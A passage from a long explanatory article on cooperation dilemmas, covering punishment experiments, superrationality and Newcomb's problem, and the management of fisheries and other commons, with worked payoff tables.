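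The cycles also depend on how people choose. If they know the makeup of the whole population and always pick the best reply to it, the shares of the three types usually settle at the balanced mixture. In a finite population that follows something like the replicator equation, the swings grow until only one type is left.

### When punishment reverses the ranking

Neither repeated play nor refusal changes who earns more when a cooperator plays with a defector. Sanctions, which are penalties or rewards that players or an authority give someone for their behavior, can change that. Suppose that in the five-player game each cooperator pays 1 to take 3 from each defector.

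| Cooperators in the group | Each cooperator earns | Each defector earns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 13 |
| 2 | 9 | 16 |
| 3 | 16 | 19 |
| 4 | 23 | 22 |
| 5 | 30 | – |

With four cooperators, a lone defector loses 12 and earns less than they do. When there are fewer cooperators, they still earn less than the defectors, because each cooperator has more defectors to punish and each defector is punished by fewer cooperators.

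Across a large well-mixed population, cooperators average more than defectors once more than half of the population cooperates. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Punishment in bipartite societies*, give the general threshold. If punishing costs a fraction λ of a contribution and the fine is a fraction γ, it is

$$x^* = \frac{(N-1)\lambda + 1 - r/N}{(N-1)(\gamma+\lambda)} = \frac{0.4 + 0.4}{4 \times 0.4} = 0.5$$

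The share of punishers has a tipping point, and a population that starts above it ends up with no defectors left to punish. How punishers first become that common is a separate problem.

### Choosing a group that punishes

In 2006, Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach let people choose whether to play with sanctions. Each session had 12 people and lasted 30 rounds. In each round, people chose between a group with sanctions and one without, then received 20 tokens to keep or contribute, with a return factor of 1.6. Everyone then received another 20 tokens, which members of the group with sanctions could spend to reward each other, one token for one, or to punish, with each token spent taking three from the other person. Someone who neither contributed nor benefited from anyone else would end a round with 40 tokens, while everyone would get 52 if all contributed fully and nobody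 punished.

At first, most people chose the group without sanctions, and they earned more there. By the last round, 93% had moved to the group with sanctions, where they earned 51.39 tokens on average, compared with 41.93 in the other group. Only 84 people took part, all in one laboratory.

Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues, in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, repeated the experiment in 2019–2021 with 1,008 people in seven European laboratories, using the original software and instructions. They decided beforehand what would count as a successful replication in each laboratory. In the last round, at least 75% of people had to choose sanctions, with a majority choosing them in most sessions, and people with sanctions had to contribute and earn significantly more than people without them. Five of the seven laboratories met these criteria. The table gives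 last-round figures.

| Laboratory | Chose sanctions | Earned with sanctions | Earned without | Lost to punishment, per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (2006) | 93% | 51.39 | 41.93 | 0.2 |
| Zurich | 97% | 50.07 | 41.17 | 1.8 |
| Utrecht | 92% | 49.06 | 41.28 | 1.9 |
| Valencia | 92% | 45.29 | 40.78 | 1.1 |
| Nuremberg | 88% | 50.58 | 42.04 | 0.7 |
| Bologna | 81% | 48.03 | 41.79 | 1.6 |
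| Warsaw | 83% | 45.79 | 41.42 | 5.0 |
| Oxford | 64% | 42.59 | 41.31 | 6.0 |

The last column follows from the others' contributions. An average contribution of 14.36 tokens in Oxford should have produced earnings of 40 + 0.6 × 14.36 = 48.6, but people earned 42.6. Rewards only move tokens from one person to another, so punishment must have destroyed the missing 6. Tokens lost to punishment are the main reason Oxford and Warsaw fell short. In Warsaw, people with sanctions contributed 18 of their 20 tokens, more than in Bologna, but still did not earn significantly more than people without sanctions. Oxford also had fewer people who chose sanctions.

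These figures compare people in different groups. By the last round, most people in the group with sanctions were contributing, while those without sanctions contributed 1 to 3 tokens, so the contributors earned more than the free riders who had stayed in groups without sanctions. In every laboratory, however, people in the group with sanctions earned less in the first round, and they usually needed about five rounds to overtake the others. Lo Iacono and colleagues caution that the prices of rewards and punishments were arbitrary and that the results may not hold in other parts of the world.

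### What punishment costs

*Winners don't punish* gives the best-known evidence against costly punishment. Dreber, Rand and colleagues (2008) had 104 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas in pairs, with a 75% chance of another round after each one. Cooperating cost 1 and gave the partner 2 or 3. In some games, players had a third option, punishment, which cost 1 and took 4 from the partner.

| Benefit to the partner | Cooperation without punishment | Cooperation with punishment |
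|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21% | 52% |
| 3 | 43% | 60% |

Punishment made people cooperate more but didn't significantly change their average payoff. The people who punished most tended to earn least, and in the games with the smaller benefit the five highest earners never punished. Meeting more defectors didn't fully explain why low earners earned less. High earners tended to respond to a defection by defecting, as in tit for tat, while low earners responded by punishing, which sometimes led the partner to punish back.

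*When Punishment Pays* argues that pairs are the wrong place to test punishment, because two people can already enforce cooperation by withholding it. In a larger group, withholding cooperation hurts everyone, whereas punishment can target only the defector. In Dreber and colleagues' game, players who punished also gave up the chance to cooperate in that round, while in most public goods experiments punishment comes after players have contributed.

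Simon Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton suspected that the earlier experiments had also been too short, so they put 207 people in groups of three for either 10 or 50 rounds. Each person had 20 tokens a round, and each token contributed gave 0.5 to every member. In some groups, members could punish each other by paying 1 token to take away 3 of the other person's. *Why punishment is worth it in the end* (Yong, 2008) reports the results.

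| Effect of being able to punish, per person per round | 10 rounds | 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions | +3.6 | +9.6 |
| Earnings | –4.7 | about +3 |

Each extra token contributed makes a group of three half a token richer. So the extra contributions were worth 1.8 tokens per person in the short game, and punishment must have cost about 6.5. In the long game they were worth 4.8, and punishment cost about 1.8. People who knew they would play for 50 rounds contributed more and punished less from the start, so the threat of punishment was often enough. *The benefits of punishment* (2008), a summary from the University of Nottingham, adds that people punished free riders even in the last round, when doing so could no longer change anyone's behaviour. Sefton thought they did so out of anger, to get even or to teach the other person a lesson.

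Dreber and colleagues had acknowledged that punishment might raise average payoffs in longer games, so the two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Gains over 50 rounds may also depend on the rules for punishment. Engelmann and Nikiforakis cite evolutionary models in which punishment is less likely to raise a group's earnings, even in the long run, if players have more ways to punish each other. Gächter and colleagues' players had only one anonymous chance to punish in each round.

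### Those who leave punishing to others

Punishment has its own free-rider problem. In the five-player group with four cooperators and one defector, each cooperator pays 1 to punish and earns 23, and the defector earns 22. If Ann contributes but stops punishing, she earns 24. The defector now pays only three fines and earns 25, more than anyone else. Ann is a second-order free rider, someone who contributes to the public good but not to the punishment that protects it. Each cooperator gains by not punishing, but if they all stop, the defector again earns 10 more than each of them.

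Second-order free riders can be punished too, but then somebody has to punish those who don't punish them. And when everybody contributes, nobody can see who would have been willing to punish. *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons* (2010) describes a model by Karl Sigmund and colleagues that compares two ways to organise punishment. In peer punishment, individuals fine defectors after the game. In pool punishment, people pay into a fund before the game, as they would to hire a guard, and the fund pays for the fines. People have to pay into the fund even when there is nobody to fine, but everyone can see at once who has not paid.

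In the model, people play in groups of five, and each contribution is tripled and shared among the other four players. People copy whoever earns more and can decline to take part. If only free riders are fined, peer punishment prevails. When pool punishment isn't an option, about 94% of a population of 100 are peer punishers in the long run. If the pool punishment fund also fines contributors who don't pay into it, pool punishers take over, and cooperation becomes more stable but average income is lower.

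Both kinds of punishment emerge only if people can stay out of the game. If everyone must take part, defectors take over, because a few punishers among many defectors lose much of their own payoff and change little. The option to stay out repeatedly breaks up the population of defectors, and cooperators who return while groups are small give punishers a chance to establish themselves.

People in experiments seem to prefer punishment that they can coordinate. Fehr and Williams (2018), in *Social Norms, Endogenous Sorting and the Culture of Cooperation*, let participants choose among four groups at the start of each of 20 rounds. One group had no punishment and another had ordinary peer punishment. In a third, members privately said how much everyone ought to contribute, then saw the average answer before they could punish each other. The fourth added an elected judge who alone could punish,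 and the whole group shared the cost of punishing so that nobody could leave it to others.

Almost nobody chose ordinary peer punishment. After a few rounds, about 45% of people were in the group with a stated norm and 55% in the one with a judge. Both groups cooperated at very high levels and needed little punishment. The judges almost never fined people who had contributed more than average, which peers sometimes do. When Fehr and Williams removed the chance to state a norm, cooperation under peer punishment fell, and the share of people in the group with a judge rose to about 70%.

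## What should one person choose without knowing who will cooperate?

Someone who wants to earn as much as possible in a single game with strangers should usually defect. Ann earns 4 more by keeping her money than by contributing, whatever her four companions do, so she doesn't need to guess how many of them will cooperate. Expecting more of them to cooperate raises her expected earnings by the same amount for both choices.

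This dominance argument is valid only if Ann's choice doesn't influence her companions' choices. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, a student reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he shouldn't study. His reasoning fails because studying makes him more likely to pass. Ann's companions choose without seeing her choice, so it can't change theirs. But if they think as she does, her choice may be evidence of theirs, and philosophers disagree about whether she should take that into account.

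### Causal and evidential reasoning

Causal decision theory recommends the choice a person expects to cause the best results. Evidential decision theory recommends the choice that would lead a person to expect the best results if they learned they had made it.

The two theories disagree most sharply about twins, meaning people who think exactly alike. Suppose Ann's four companions are her twins in this sense. If she contributes, they will too, and she will earn 30. If she keeps her money, they will too, and she will earn 10. Under evidential reasoning, she should contribute. Under causal reasoning, she should keep the money, because her choice doesn't affect theirs and, whatever they do, she earns 4 more by keeping it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes cooperation between twins as "auspicious but not efficacious", meaning that it is a good sign but does not help cause the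 good result.

The philosopher John Leslie (1991) took the other side. He imagined having an exact double in another half of the universe, so that whenever he threw a stone, his double threw one too. He granted that his throw did not truly cause his double's, but he thought this "quasi-causing" was just as good for getting things done.

Evidential reasoning also applies when Ann's companions aren't exact copies of her. Let q_C be the share of them she expects to cooperate if she contributes, and q_D the share she expects to cooperate if she keeps her money. Her expected payoffs follow the same formulas as for assortment, with q_C and q_D in place of p_C and p_D, so contributing looks better when q_C – q_D is more than 1/6. But q_C and q_D are one person's beliefs about the same four people, whereas p_C and p_D are the shares of cooperators among the companions that cooperators and defectors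 actually meet. For example, if Ann expects 50% of her companions to cooperate when she contributes and 30% when she keeps her money, she expects 18 from contributing and 17.2 from keeping.

### Superrationality

In *Metamagical Themas* (1985), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued that rationality can link people's choices. In 1983 he had written to 20 friends and asked each to choose one move, C (cooperate) or D (defect), to play in a prisoner's dilemma against each of the other 19. Two cooperators got $3 each, two defectors got $1 each, and a defector who met a cooperator got $5 and left the cooperator with nothing. Each player would get $57 if all cooperated and $19 if all defected.

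Hofstadter reasoned that people who face the same problem and think correctly must reach the same answer, just as two schoolchildren who divide 507 by 13 will both get 39. Either everyone cooperates and earns $57 or everyone defects and earns $19, so a rational player should cooperate. He called people who reason this way superrational. They must also expect the others to be superrational, and expect the others to expect it, and so on.

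Fourteen of Hofstadter's friends defected and got $43 each, while six cooperated and got $15 each. One defector compared the game to a choice between two buttons, one of which always pays more. The cooperators he quotes had different reasons from his. One flipped a coin, another didn't want a magazine to record him as a defector, and a third said he would feel better with the smaller sum. Hofstadter later wished his letter had stressed how rational all the players were, so the result shows that the argument doesn't come naturally to people, not that it fails among people who accept it.

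The argument also has a gap, because even if correct reasoning leads everyone to the same answer, that answer could be to defect. Hofstadter picks the answer that would be better if everyone gave it, but a causal theorist would say that rational players get $19 each in this game. Binmore, who thinks defection is rational by definition in a true prisoner's dilemma, calls the argument for cooperating the "Symmetry Fallacy" and credits its invention to the psychologist Anatole Rapoport.

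### The prisoner's dilemma as Newcomb's problem

Philosophers usually discuss this disagreement through Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. A person can take a closed box, or take both it and a transparent box that holds $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted the person would take only that box, or left it empty if it predicted they would take both. Taking both yields $1,000 more whatever the closed box holds, but people who take only the closed box usually leave with $1 million.

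In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979), the philosopher David Lewis argued that the two problems are the same. In his version of the dilemma, each of two prisoners can take $1,000, and each receives $1 million if and only if the other does not take the $1,000. The other prisoner plays the part of Newcomb's predictor, because one way to predict what I will do is to watch a replica of me in my situation, and another person in that situation is an imperfect replica.

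The replica can be very imperfect. Suppose a person estimates the chance that the other will match them if they take the thousand, and the chance if they leave it. Evidential reasoning favours leaving the thousand when the average of these chances, their estimate of reliability, exceeds (1 + r)/2, where r is the smaller prize divided by the larger one. For Lewis's prizes, this threshold is 50.05%. In the five-player game, defecting is worth 4 and the companions' contributions are worth up to 24, so r is 1/6 and the threshold is 7/12, or about 58%.

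Lewis would defect and take the thousand however alike the two prisoners were, because what he takes doesn't affect whether he gets the million. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, he says people who take one box see a choice between a million and a thousand, but he saw no such choice because the million was either already there or not.

Each side may also have a different game in mind. Schmidt-Petri (2004), in *Newcomb's Problem and Repeated Prisoners Dilemmas*, uses Lewis's comparison to argue that taking both boxes is right in a single game and taking one is right in a game that repeats indefinitely. People may be drawn to cooperate in a single game partly because of habits that work well in repeated ones.

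### Perceived similarity

The psychologist Ilan Fischer turned similar reasoning into a theory of how people actually behave, which he called subjective expected relative similarity. Players estimate the chance that their partner will make the same choice as they do. They cooperate if this chance is higher than a threshold that depends on the payoffs:

$$p^* = \frac{T-S}{(T-S)+(R-P)}$$

| Game | T | R | P | S | Cooperate if the chance of a match exceeds |
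|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis's prizes | $1,001,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $0 | 50.05% |
| Five-player game, for each pair | 6 | 5 | 0 | –1 | 58.3% |
| Hofstadter's game | $5 | $3 | $1 | $0 | 71.4% |

In one test, 140 students each played a single prisoner's dilemma with a partner they had just met. The partners first sat side by side and guessed whether sequences of symbols came from a basketball player's shots or from coin tosses, so each could form an impression of how the other thought. In the game with a threshold of 61%, 73.6% of the students cooperated, and in the game with a threshold of 83%, 43.5% did. Across both games, 64.5% of the students who rated their partner as similar cooperated, compared with 46.8% of those who rated their partner as less similar.

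Neither result shows that people reason evidentially. In a game with a lower threshold, cooperators also give up less relative to what their partners gain, so generous people would cooperate more in it too. The students also rated their partners after choosing, and someone who has just cooperated may like to think their partner is similar. An earlier experiment with 215 students avoids the second problem because the researchers influenced how similar the partners seemed. In that experiment, 47% cooperated when similarity was high and 29% when it was low. But people may simply be kinder to those who resemble them.

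Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, instead define similarity as the chance that if one player changed their choice, another would switch along with them. Otherwise the other player stays put. Their model is meant to describe how AI language models choose. If everyone in the five-player game is defecting and Ann considers contributing, she expects 6 plus 24 times the similarity. If the similarity is above 1/6, this is more than the 10 she gets by defecting. In Kundu and colleagues' public goods game, with three players and a return factor of 1.5, the similarity must be above 1/2 for contributing to have the higher expected payoff.

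A threshold of 1/6 on this measure is equivalent to one of 58% on Fischer's. A companion whose choice is unrelated to Ann's has a similarity of 0 in Kundu and colleagues' model, but would still match her about half the time by chance if half of all people cooperated.

### How much one choice reveals

Even someone who accepts evidential reasoning needs a reason to think that their own choice is evidence about what others will do. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (2026), the statistician Radford Neal calculates how strong that evidence could be. Suppose Ann thinks she is a typical player, and her knowledge of the others is equivalent to having watched n typical people play, half of whom cooperated. Her own choice is then one more observation. In Neal's model, the share of cooperators she expects is 1/(n + 1) higher if she contributes than if she keeps her money.

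In the five-player game, this difference is above 1/6 only if n is less than 5. If Ann has watched four people, she expects 20.4 from contributing and 19.6 from keeping her money. If she has watched ten, she expects 19.1 from contributing and 20.9 from keeping it. Anyone who knows that people in 237 published games contributed about half their money in the first round already has far too much evidence about others for their own choice to add much. With Lewis's prizes, where the threshold is much lower, a person could have watched nearly 1,000 people and still have an evidential reason to cooperate.

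In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, Caspar Oesterheld, who accepts superrationality, reaches a similar conclusion about its use among people. He imagines a game in which each of 20 players can either give every other player $2 or take $5. A postal worker who is nearly always right tells one player that 18 of the other 19 will defect. That player's choice is now almost no evidence of what the others will do, so the player should defect. The same would be true if the postal worker had said that everyone else would cooperate. If all the players hear such predictions, they all have reason to defect, which would earn them $5 each. Without the predictions, they might all have cooperated and earned $38 each. Oesterheld thinks people on Earth usually know enough about each other that superrationality has little effect on their dealings.

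A person's own inclinations can also give them, before they choose, the evidence about others that their choice would have provided. One of Hofstadter's friends, Scott Buresh, noticed that he wanted to cooperate about a third of the time. He assumed that he was typical, predicted that six or seven players would cooperate, and defected. His prediction was right. Hofstadter objected that Buresh had forgotten that the others might make the same calculation. The philosopher Arif Ahmed, whom Neal quotes, similarly argues that if two people share a way of deliberating, and not just an initial inclination, only the final decision reveals where that deliberation leads.

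Neal replies with a case where evidential reasoning gives strange advice. A conscientious voter supports the liberal candidate but knows that most conscientious people support the conservative. If this voter's decision to vote is evidence that other conscientious people will vote, it is bad news for the liberal candidate. Evidential reasoning therefore recommends staying at home, even if voting takes almost no effort and adds a vote for the voter's own candidate.

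### Similar reasoners in a mixed population

Some people in a mixed population will cooperate or defect whatever arguments they hear, so Ann can't infer their choices from her own. Suppose that groups form at random from a large population, where some fraction of people think as Ann does and will make the same choice as her, while the rest have fixed choices.

| Think like Ann | Always defect | Always cooperate | Ann expects if she contributes | Ann expects if she keeps |
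|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 40% | 18 | 19.6 |
| 25% | 50% | 25% | 18 | 16 |
| 25% | 75% | 0% | 12 | 10 |

If a tenth of the population reasons like Ann, contributing raises the share of cooperators she expects from 40% to 50%, which is not enough to make this the better choice. If a quarter does, contributing is better by 2, even if constant defectors replace all the constant cooperators. Only the share of similar reasoners matters, and it must exceed 1/6. If Ann is also unsure that similar reasoners will decide as she does, she has to multiply their share by the probability that they will. With a quarter of the population similar and a 60% chance that each would switch along with her, the result is 0.15, which is below 1/6, so she should keep her money.

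The requirement is easier to meet in a small group whose members Ann knows. If one of her four companions is a twin who always chooses as she does, Ann gets back 6 from her own contribution and 6 from the twin's. The total of 12 is more than the 10 she gives up.

Cooperating for this reason still leaves Ann earning less than the defectors. If half the population always defects and a quarter thinks like her, she and the others like her each expect 18 by contributing, while the constant defectors expect 22. If Ann and the others like her all keep their money instead, every defector expects 16, so their cooperation earns them 2 more each and the constant defectors 6 more each. Whether that counts as success depends on whether Ann cares about how much she earns or about her share of the total.

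Defenders of taking one box in Newcomb's problem often ask why, if taking both is so rational, two-boxers aren't rich. Neal points out that this argument doesn't support cooperating in a well-mixed population. If people pair off at random to play Lewis's version of the dilemma, cooperators end up $1,000 poorer on average than defectors. Cooperators could be richer if people played only within groups that had different shares of cooperators, as in the 4–1 division. Neal would still defect, because he couldn't choose which group he came from.

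Causal reasoning can favor cooperation when a person decides early enough. Oesterheld imagines someone who learns that a perfect copying machine will duplicate them overnight and that they will play against the copies in the morning. A causal reasoner who waits until morning will defect, and so will all the copies. But becoming a committed cooperator tonight, before the copies exist, will make the copies cooperate too. The causal reasoner should therefore commit tonight if there is a way to make the commitment binding.

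## What do these results mean for pastures, fisheries and other shared resources?

In a pasture or a fishery, people who take more usually earn more than those who hold back, just as defectors do in a public goods game. Holding back can earn someone even less than contributing does in the game, because other users may take part of what that person leaves. Whether the resource survives depends largely on who has access to it and which rules they follow.

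### Hardin's herdsman

*The Tragedy of the Commons* (Hardin, 1968) describes a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds an animal keeps all the proceeds, which Hardin counted as a gain of nearly 1. Hardin counted the overgrazing as a loss of 1, but all the herdsmen share that loss, so each bears only a fraction of it. The herdsman therefore adds another animal, and so does every other herdsman, until they ruin the pasture.

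Dawes corrected the arithmetic by pointing out that if the herdsman gains 1 and overgrazing causes a total loss of 1, the extra animal only moves wealth from the others to him. For a true dilemma, the group's loss must exceed the herdsman's gain. In Dawes's example, a pasture supports ten bulls at 1,000 pounds each, but eleven bulls would weigh only 900 pounds each. The herdsman who adds the eleventh has two 900-pound bulls instead of one 1,000-pound bull, a gain of 800 pounds. The other nine herdsmen, with one bull each, lose 100 pounds apiece, so the total falls from 10,000 pounds to 9,900.

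Suppose each further bull takes another 100 pounds off every animal, and the other herdsmen add a second bull one after another. The second herdsman to do so gains 700 pounds, the third 600, and the eighth 100. The ninth would gain nothing, so they stop at 18 bulls of 200 pounds each, or 3,600 pounds in total. The eight herdsmen with two bulls have 400 pounds each and the two who held back have 200, so the defectors are twice as rich as the cooperators. Hardin wrote that each man would increase his herd "without limit". In this example the herdsmen do stop, but only after everyone has become much poorer than at the start.

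### A lake with three users

Overuse is usually a matter of degree, so a better model lets users choose how much to take. Suppose three people fish a lake, and each unit of effort earns 12 minus the total effort of all three. If the other two put in s units in total, a user who puts in e units earns e(12 – s – e), which is highest when e = (12 – s)/2.

If all three follow their self-interest, each uses 3 units, because the other two use 6 and half of the remaining 6 is 3. Each unit then earns 3, so each user earns 9. If all three limit themselves to 2 units each, each unit earns 6 and each user earns 12. In the table, the restrained users keep to 2 units and the others choose whatever earns them the most.

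| Restrained users | Effort of each other user | Each restrained user earns | Each other user earns | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | – | 9 | 27 |
| 1 | 3.33 | 6.67 | 11.1 | 28.9 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| 3 | – | 12 | – | 36 |

When one of three users cuts effort from 3 to 2, that user earns 2.33 less than if nobody held back. Each unit of effort now earns more, so the other two each expand from 3 to 3.33, and total effort falls by only a third of a unit. If the others had stayed at 3, the restrained user would have earned 8 and the group 32. With ten users instead of three, the others would replace nine tenths of any effort one user gave up.

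Even two users who hold back together earn only 8 each instead of 9. Schelling's k, the size of the smallest group whose members gain by cooperating, is therefore all three users here, compared with two players in the five-player public goods game.

This does not happen in the linear public goods game. Each player there gains 4 by keeping their own money, whatever the others contribute, so one player's contribution gives the others no reason to change what they do, and it raises the group total by the full 20. People may also react to more than their own earnings. A conditional cooperator who sees someone take less might also take less, instead of taking more.

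In a 1919 report on the Alaskan salmon fisheries, US government biologists wrote that whatever fish a canner spared, "his competitors will thankfully accept and place in cans" (quoted in Karpoff, 2021, *The Tragedy of 'The Tragedy of the Commons'*).

### What free entry does

Without any agreement, the three users still earn 27 between them, three quarters of the 36 they could earn. They earn much less if anyone can join. Fourteen years before Hardin's article, *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource* (Gordon, 1954) argued that the sea is overfished because its resources yield no economic rent, meaning income beyond the cost of catching the fish. *Building Integrated Models in Environmental and Natural Resource Economics* calls the paper seminal for models that join an economy to an ecosystem.

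If each unit of effort on the lake costs 3 in fuel and labour, newcomers keep arriving as long as a unit catches more than 3, so total effort rises to 9. The catch is then 27 and costs 27, which leaves no profit. A single owner would use half as much effort (4.5 units), catch more fish (33.75) and make a profit of 20.25.

If users could keep others out, three of them would make a total profit of 15.2 without any agreement between them, and ten would make 6.7. According to Karpoff, Gordon's account differs from Hardin's in an important way. Hardin worried that users would exhaust the resource, but in Gordon's model the resource can survive and still be worth almost nothing to its users. Karpoff adds that when some fishers are more efficient than others, competition destroys only part of the value.

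Wolfram's *Quasi-Rent in Open Access Fisheries* models a fishery over time, with fishing effort growing in proportion to profit. Fishers can make profits or losses while the fishery adjusts, but they earn no rent once it reaches equilibrium.

### A stock that shrinks

Income on the lake is 12 minus total effort because fishing reduces the number of fish. In the standard model that combines Gordon's economics with the biology of a growing stock, which Lindroos, in *One-player game*, sets out, the stock settles at

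$$\text{long-run stock} = K\left(1-\frac{qE}{g}\right)$$

where K is the stock without fishing, E is total effort, q is the fraction of the stock that one unit of effort catches in a year, and g is the yearly growth rate of a small stock. If K is 240 tonnes, q is 5% and g is 60%, the long-run stock is 240 – 20E. Each unit catches 5% of that, which is 12 – E. The stock is 120 tonnes if all three users hold back to 2 units and 60 tonnes if all use 3. If total effort reaches 12, the stock eventually disappears.

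But the stock takes years to adjust, so a defector's gain changes over time. Suppose the three users have long been holding back and catching 12 tonnes each. The table shows what happens if one user moves to 3 units while the others stay at 2, and what happens if all three move to 3.

| Year | One defects: the defector catches | One defects: each of the others catches | All defect: each catches |
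|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 12 | 18 |
| 2 | 17.1 | 11.4 | 15.3 |
| 3 | 16.5 | 11.0 | 13.7 |
| 5 | 15.8 | 10.5 | 11.9 |
| 10 | 15.2 | 10.1 | 10.0 |
| Long run | 15 | 10 | 9 |

A lone defector gains 6 tonnes in the first year, and the others lose nothing until the second. The defector's yearly gain then shrinks towards 3 tonnes. If all three defect, they all catch more than before for four years. In the thirteenth year, their total catch since the change first falls below what they would have caught by holding back.

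Rebuilding an overfished stock also takes time. If three users who have fished the stock down to 60 tonnes all cut back to 2 units, each catches only 6 tonnes in the first year instead of 9, and their catch doesn't pass 9 until the fifth year. They benefit from cutting back only if they can wait that long.

### Connections that back off early

The internet is a real example of a mixed population. Each computer on a shared network runs a program that sets how fast it sends data. If all the computers send too fast, the network becomes so congested that much of the data never arrives. *Superrationality and network flow control*, a discussion on LessWrong, compares two kinds of program. Reno programs speed up until the network starts to lose data, while Vegas programs speed up only until data starts to arrive late, which happens shortly before any is lost.

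According to a commenter there, a network that runs only Vegas has much shorter delays than one that runs only Reno, and moves data almost as fast. But when the two share a network, the Reno connections get the vast majority of the capacity. When a Vegas connection slows down, it frees capacity, and the Reno connections speed up until they use it up. The commenter gives no measurements, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

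Reno is itself fairly cooperative. Early internet software sent data as fast as it could, which caused collapses. Hardly any software still does this, even though it would be best for a single user as long as the network held up. Most users never change the program that came with their computer, so the mixture depends on a few designers. The original post describes MIT researchers who designed such programs on the assumption that every computer would run the same one, which is an application of superrational reasoning.

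### A simulated kingdom

On the lake, users cooperate by taking less, but people can also cooperate by improving a shared resource. *Cooperative Behavior in Pre-State Societies* (2025) describes a computer simulation inspired by ancient Aksum, a kingdom in what is now Ethiopia and Eritrea. Simulated farmers gather food on a map of the region and play a public goods game near the sites of early settlements. Cooperators give 10% of their food and defectors give nothing. If the donations reach a threshold, the surrounding land becomes more fertile for everyone, but the improvement fades unless later games also succeed.

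With the game switched on, the population peaked at about 3,200, compared with 2,400 without it. Both populations then settled at about 2,100. *Cooperation, Defection, and the Commons* (Vasellini, Cecconi and Vilone, 2026) reproduces this pattern with three equations, for the number of cooperators, the number of defectors and the number of people the land can support. In this model, cooperators reproduce slightly more slowly than defectors because they give food away. The land improves while at least half the population cooperates and otherwise declines to its original state.

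In the main example, the ratio of cooperators to defectors falls by about 4.5% per generation. Cooperators start as 98% of the population, so they take about 90 generations to lose their majority. During that time the land's capacity rises by about 30%, and then it falls back. More fertile land would make the boom larger but not longer, because it helps both types equally and so doesn't affect their ratio.

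Cooperators die out in the equations, but in the simulation about 40% of the population still cooperates at the end. Some children of defectors become cooperators by mutation, and cooperators lose nothing by cooperating away from the settlements. Even so, the simulated population ends up no larger than it would have been without cooperation.

Vasellini and colleagues did not fit the equations to historical data, so the model shows what a collapse caused by free riding would look like but is not evidence that one happened in Aksum. Historians disagree about why Aksum declined. The geographer Karl Butzer proposed in 1981 that environmental damage was responsible, but later argued that social causes usually matter more when societies collapse. Recent studies of ancient charcoal in the region found no abrupt environmental change, and another explanation is that Aksum lost its Red Sea trade. Vasellini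 and colleagues conclude that a society can stay above its land's natural limit only with institutions that penalise free riders or exclude them from the benefits.

### Coercion, property or the users' own rules

Hardin's solution was "mutual coercion mutually agreed upon", such as laws and taxes that people accept because everyone else is bound by them too. He compared overuse to bank robbery, which nobody expects to prevent by appealing to conscience. His main concern was population growth, and he wanted to end people's freedom to have as many children as they like.

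Dawes pointed out that coercion uses up some of the resources it is meant to protect. He imagined a collective farm that pays an agent to stop workers from selling its produce privately, when the agent could be doing farm work instead. On the three-user lake, where restraint raises total earnings from 27 to 36, enforcement is worthwhile only if it costs less than 9. Dawes also cited evidence that people tended to be best off in the least authoritarian societies. Defenders of strong government replied that those societies may simply have been lucky with natural resources, or may have needed a more authoritarian state earlier in their history.

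Hardin also accepted private property as a way to avoid the tragedy, but Karpoff thinks he misunderstood the cause. In Karpoff's view it was the lack of exclusive rights, not freedom in a limited world. Economists in this tradition would rather give fishers catch quotas they can sell than regulate boat length or fishing days, because a fisher with a guaranteed share of the catch has no reason to race for it. Harold Demsetz, one of these economists, argued that private property tends to develop once the losses from open access exceed the cost of defining and enforcing the rights. Hardin himself noted a weakness of private property, which is that a factory owner whose land extends to the middle of a stream may think he has a right to pollute it.

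In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom showed that users can also manage a shared resource themselves, as some communities had done for a long time without a government regulator or private owners. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a 1517 rule forbade villagers to send more cows to the shared mountain pasture than they could feed through the winter. At Alanya in Turkey, fishers drew lots for the fishing spots and moved to the next spot each day. The rule was easy to enforce because anyone who took the wrong spot soon met the person whose turn it was.

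According to Wikipedia's *Tragedy of the commons*, open-access resources may collapse through overuse, but many communities with regulated access have used theirs prudently. Hardin's pasture had no such rules. Feeny, Berkes and colleagues (1990) reviewed research on shared resources from the two decades after his article. They note that his explanation for overuse became the most widely accepted, although the economists Gordon and Anthony Scott usually get credit for the theory. Ostrom also described communities that failed, such as a Sri Lankan fishing village that could not stop the number of nets from growing. Her cases show that users can govern themselves, but because she chose the cases, they don't show how often users succeed.

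### Is a commons a prisoner's dilemma?

In *The Possibility of Cooperation* (1987), the political scientist Michael Taylor argued that many shared-resource problems are games such as Chicken or Assurance rather than prisoner's dilemmas.

The lake can illustrate both. If each user can take only 2 or 3 units, the original game is a social dilemma in Dawes's sense, because taking 3 always earns more than taking 2. Now suppose the stock collapses and everyone gets nothing if all three take 3. A user whose two companions both take 3 then earns 8 by taking 2 and nothing by taking 3. But if only one companion takes 3, taking 3 earns 12 and taking 2 earns 10. This is a version of Chicken, and it settles with one user taking 2 and earning 8 while the other two take 3 and earn 12. The user who takes 2 earns less than the others but would earn nothing by switching to 3.

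If instead the stock survives only when all three hold back, the game is an Assurance game. Nobody gains by taking more while the other two hold back, so the users need confidence in one another rather than penalties. In Chicken, by contrast, each user wants someone else to hold back, and may try to be the first to commit to taking 3.

A commenter in the LessWrong discussion made a related point about networks. In a prisoner's dilemma, everyone would send as much data as possible, but in a commons no user wants to do that, because the amount worth sending depends on how much the others send.

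### Evidence from fishers and forest users

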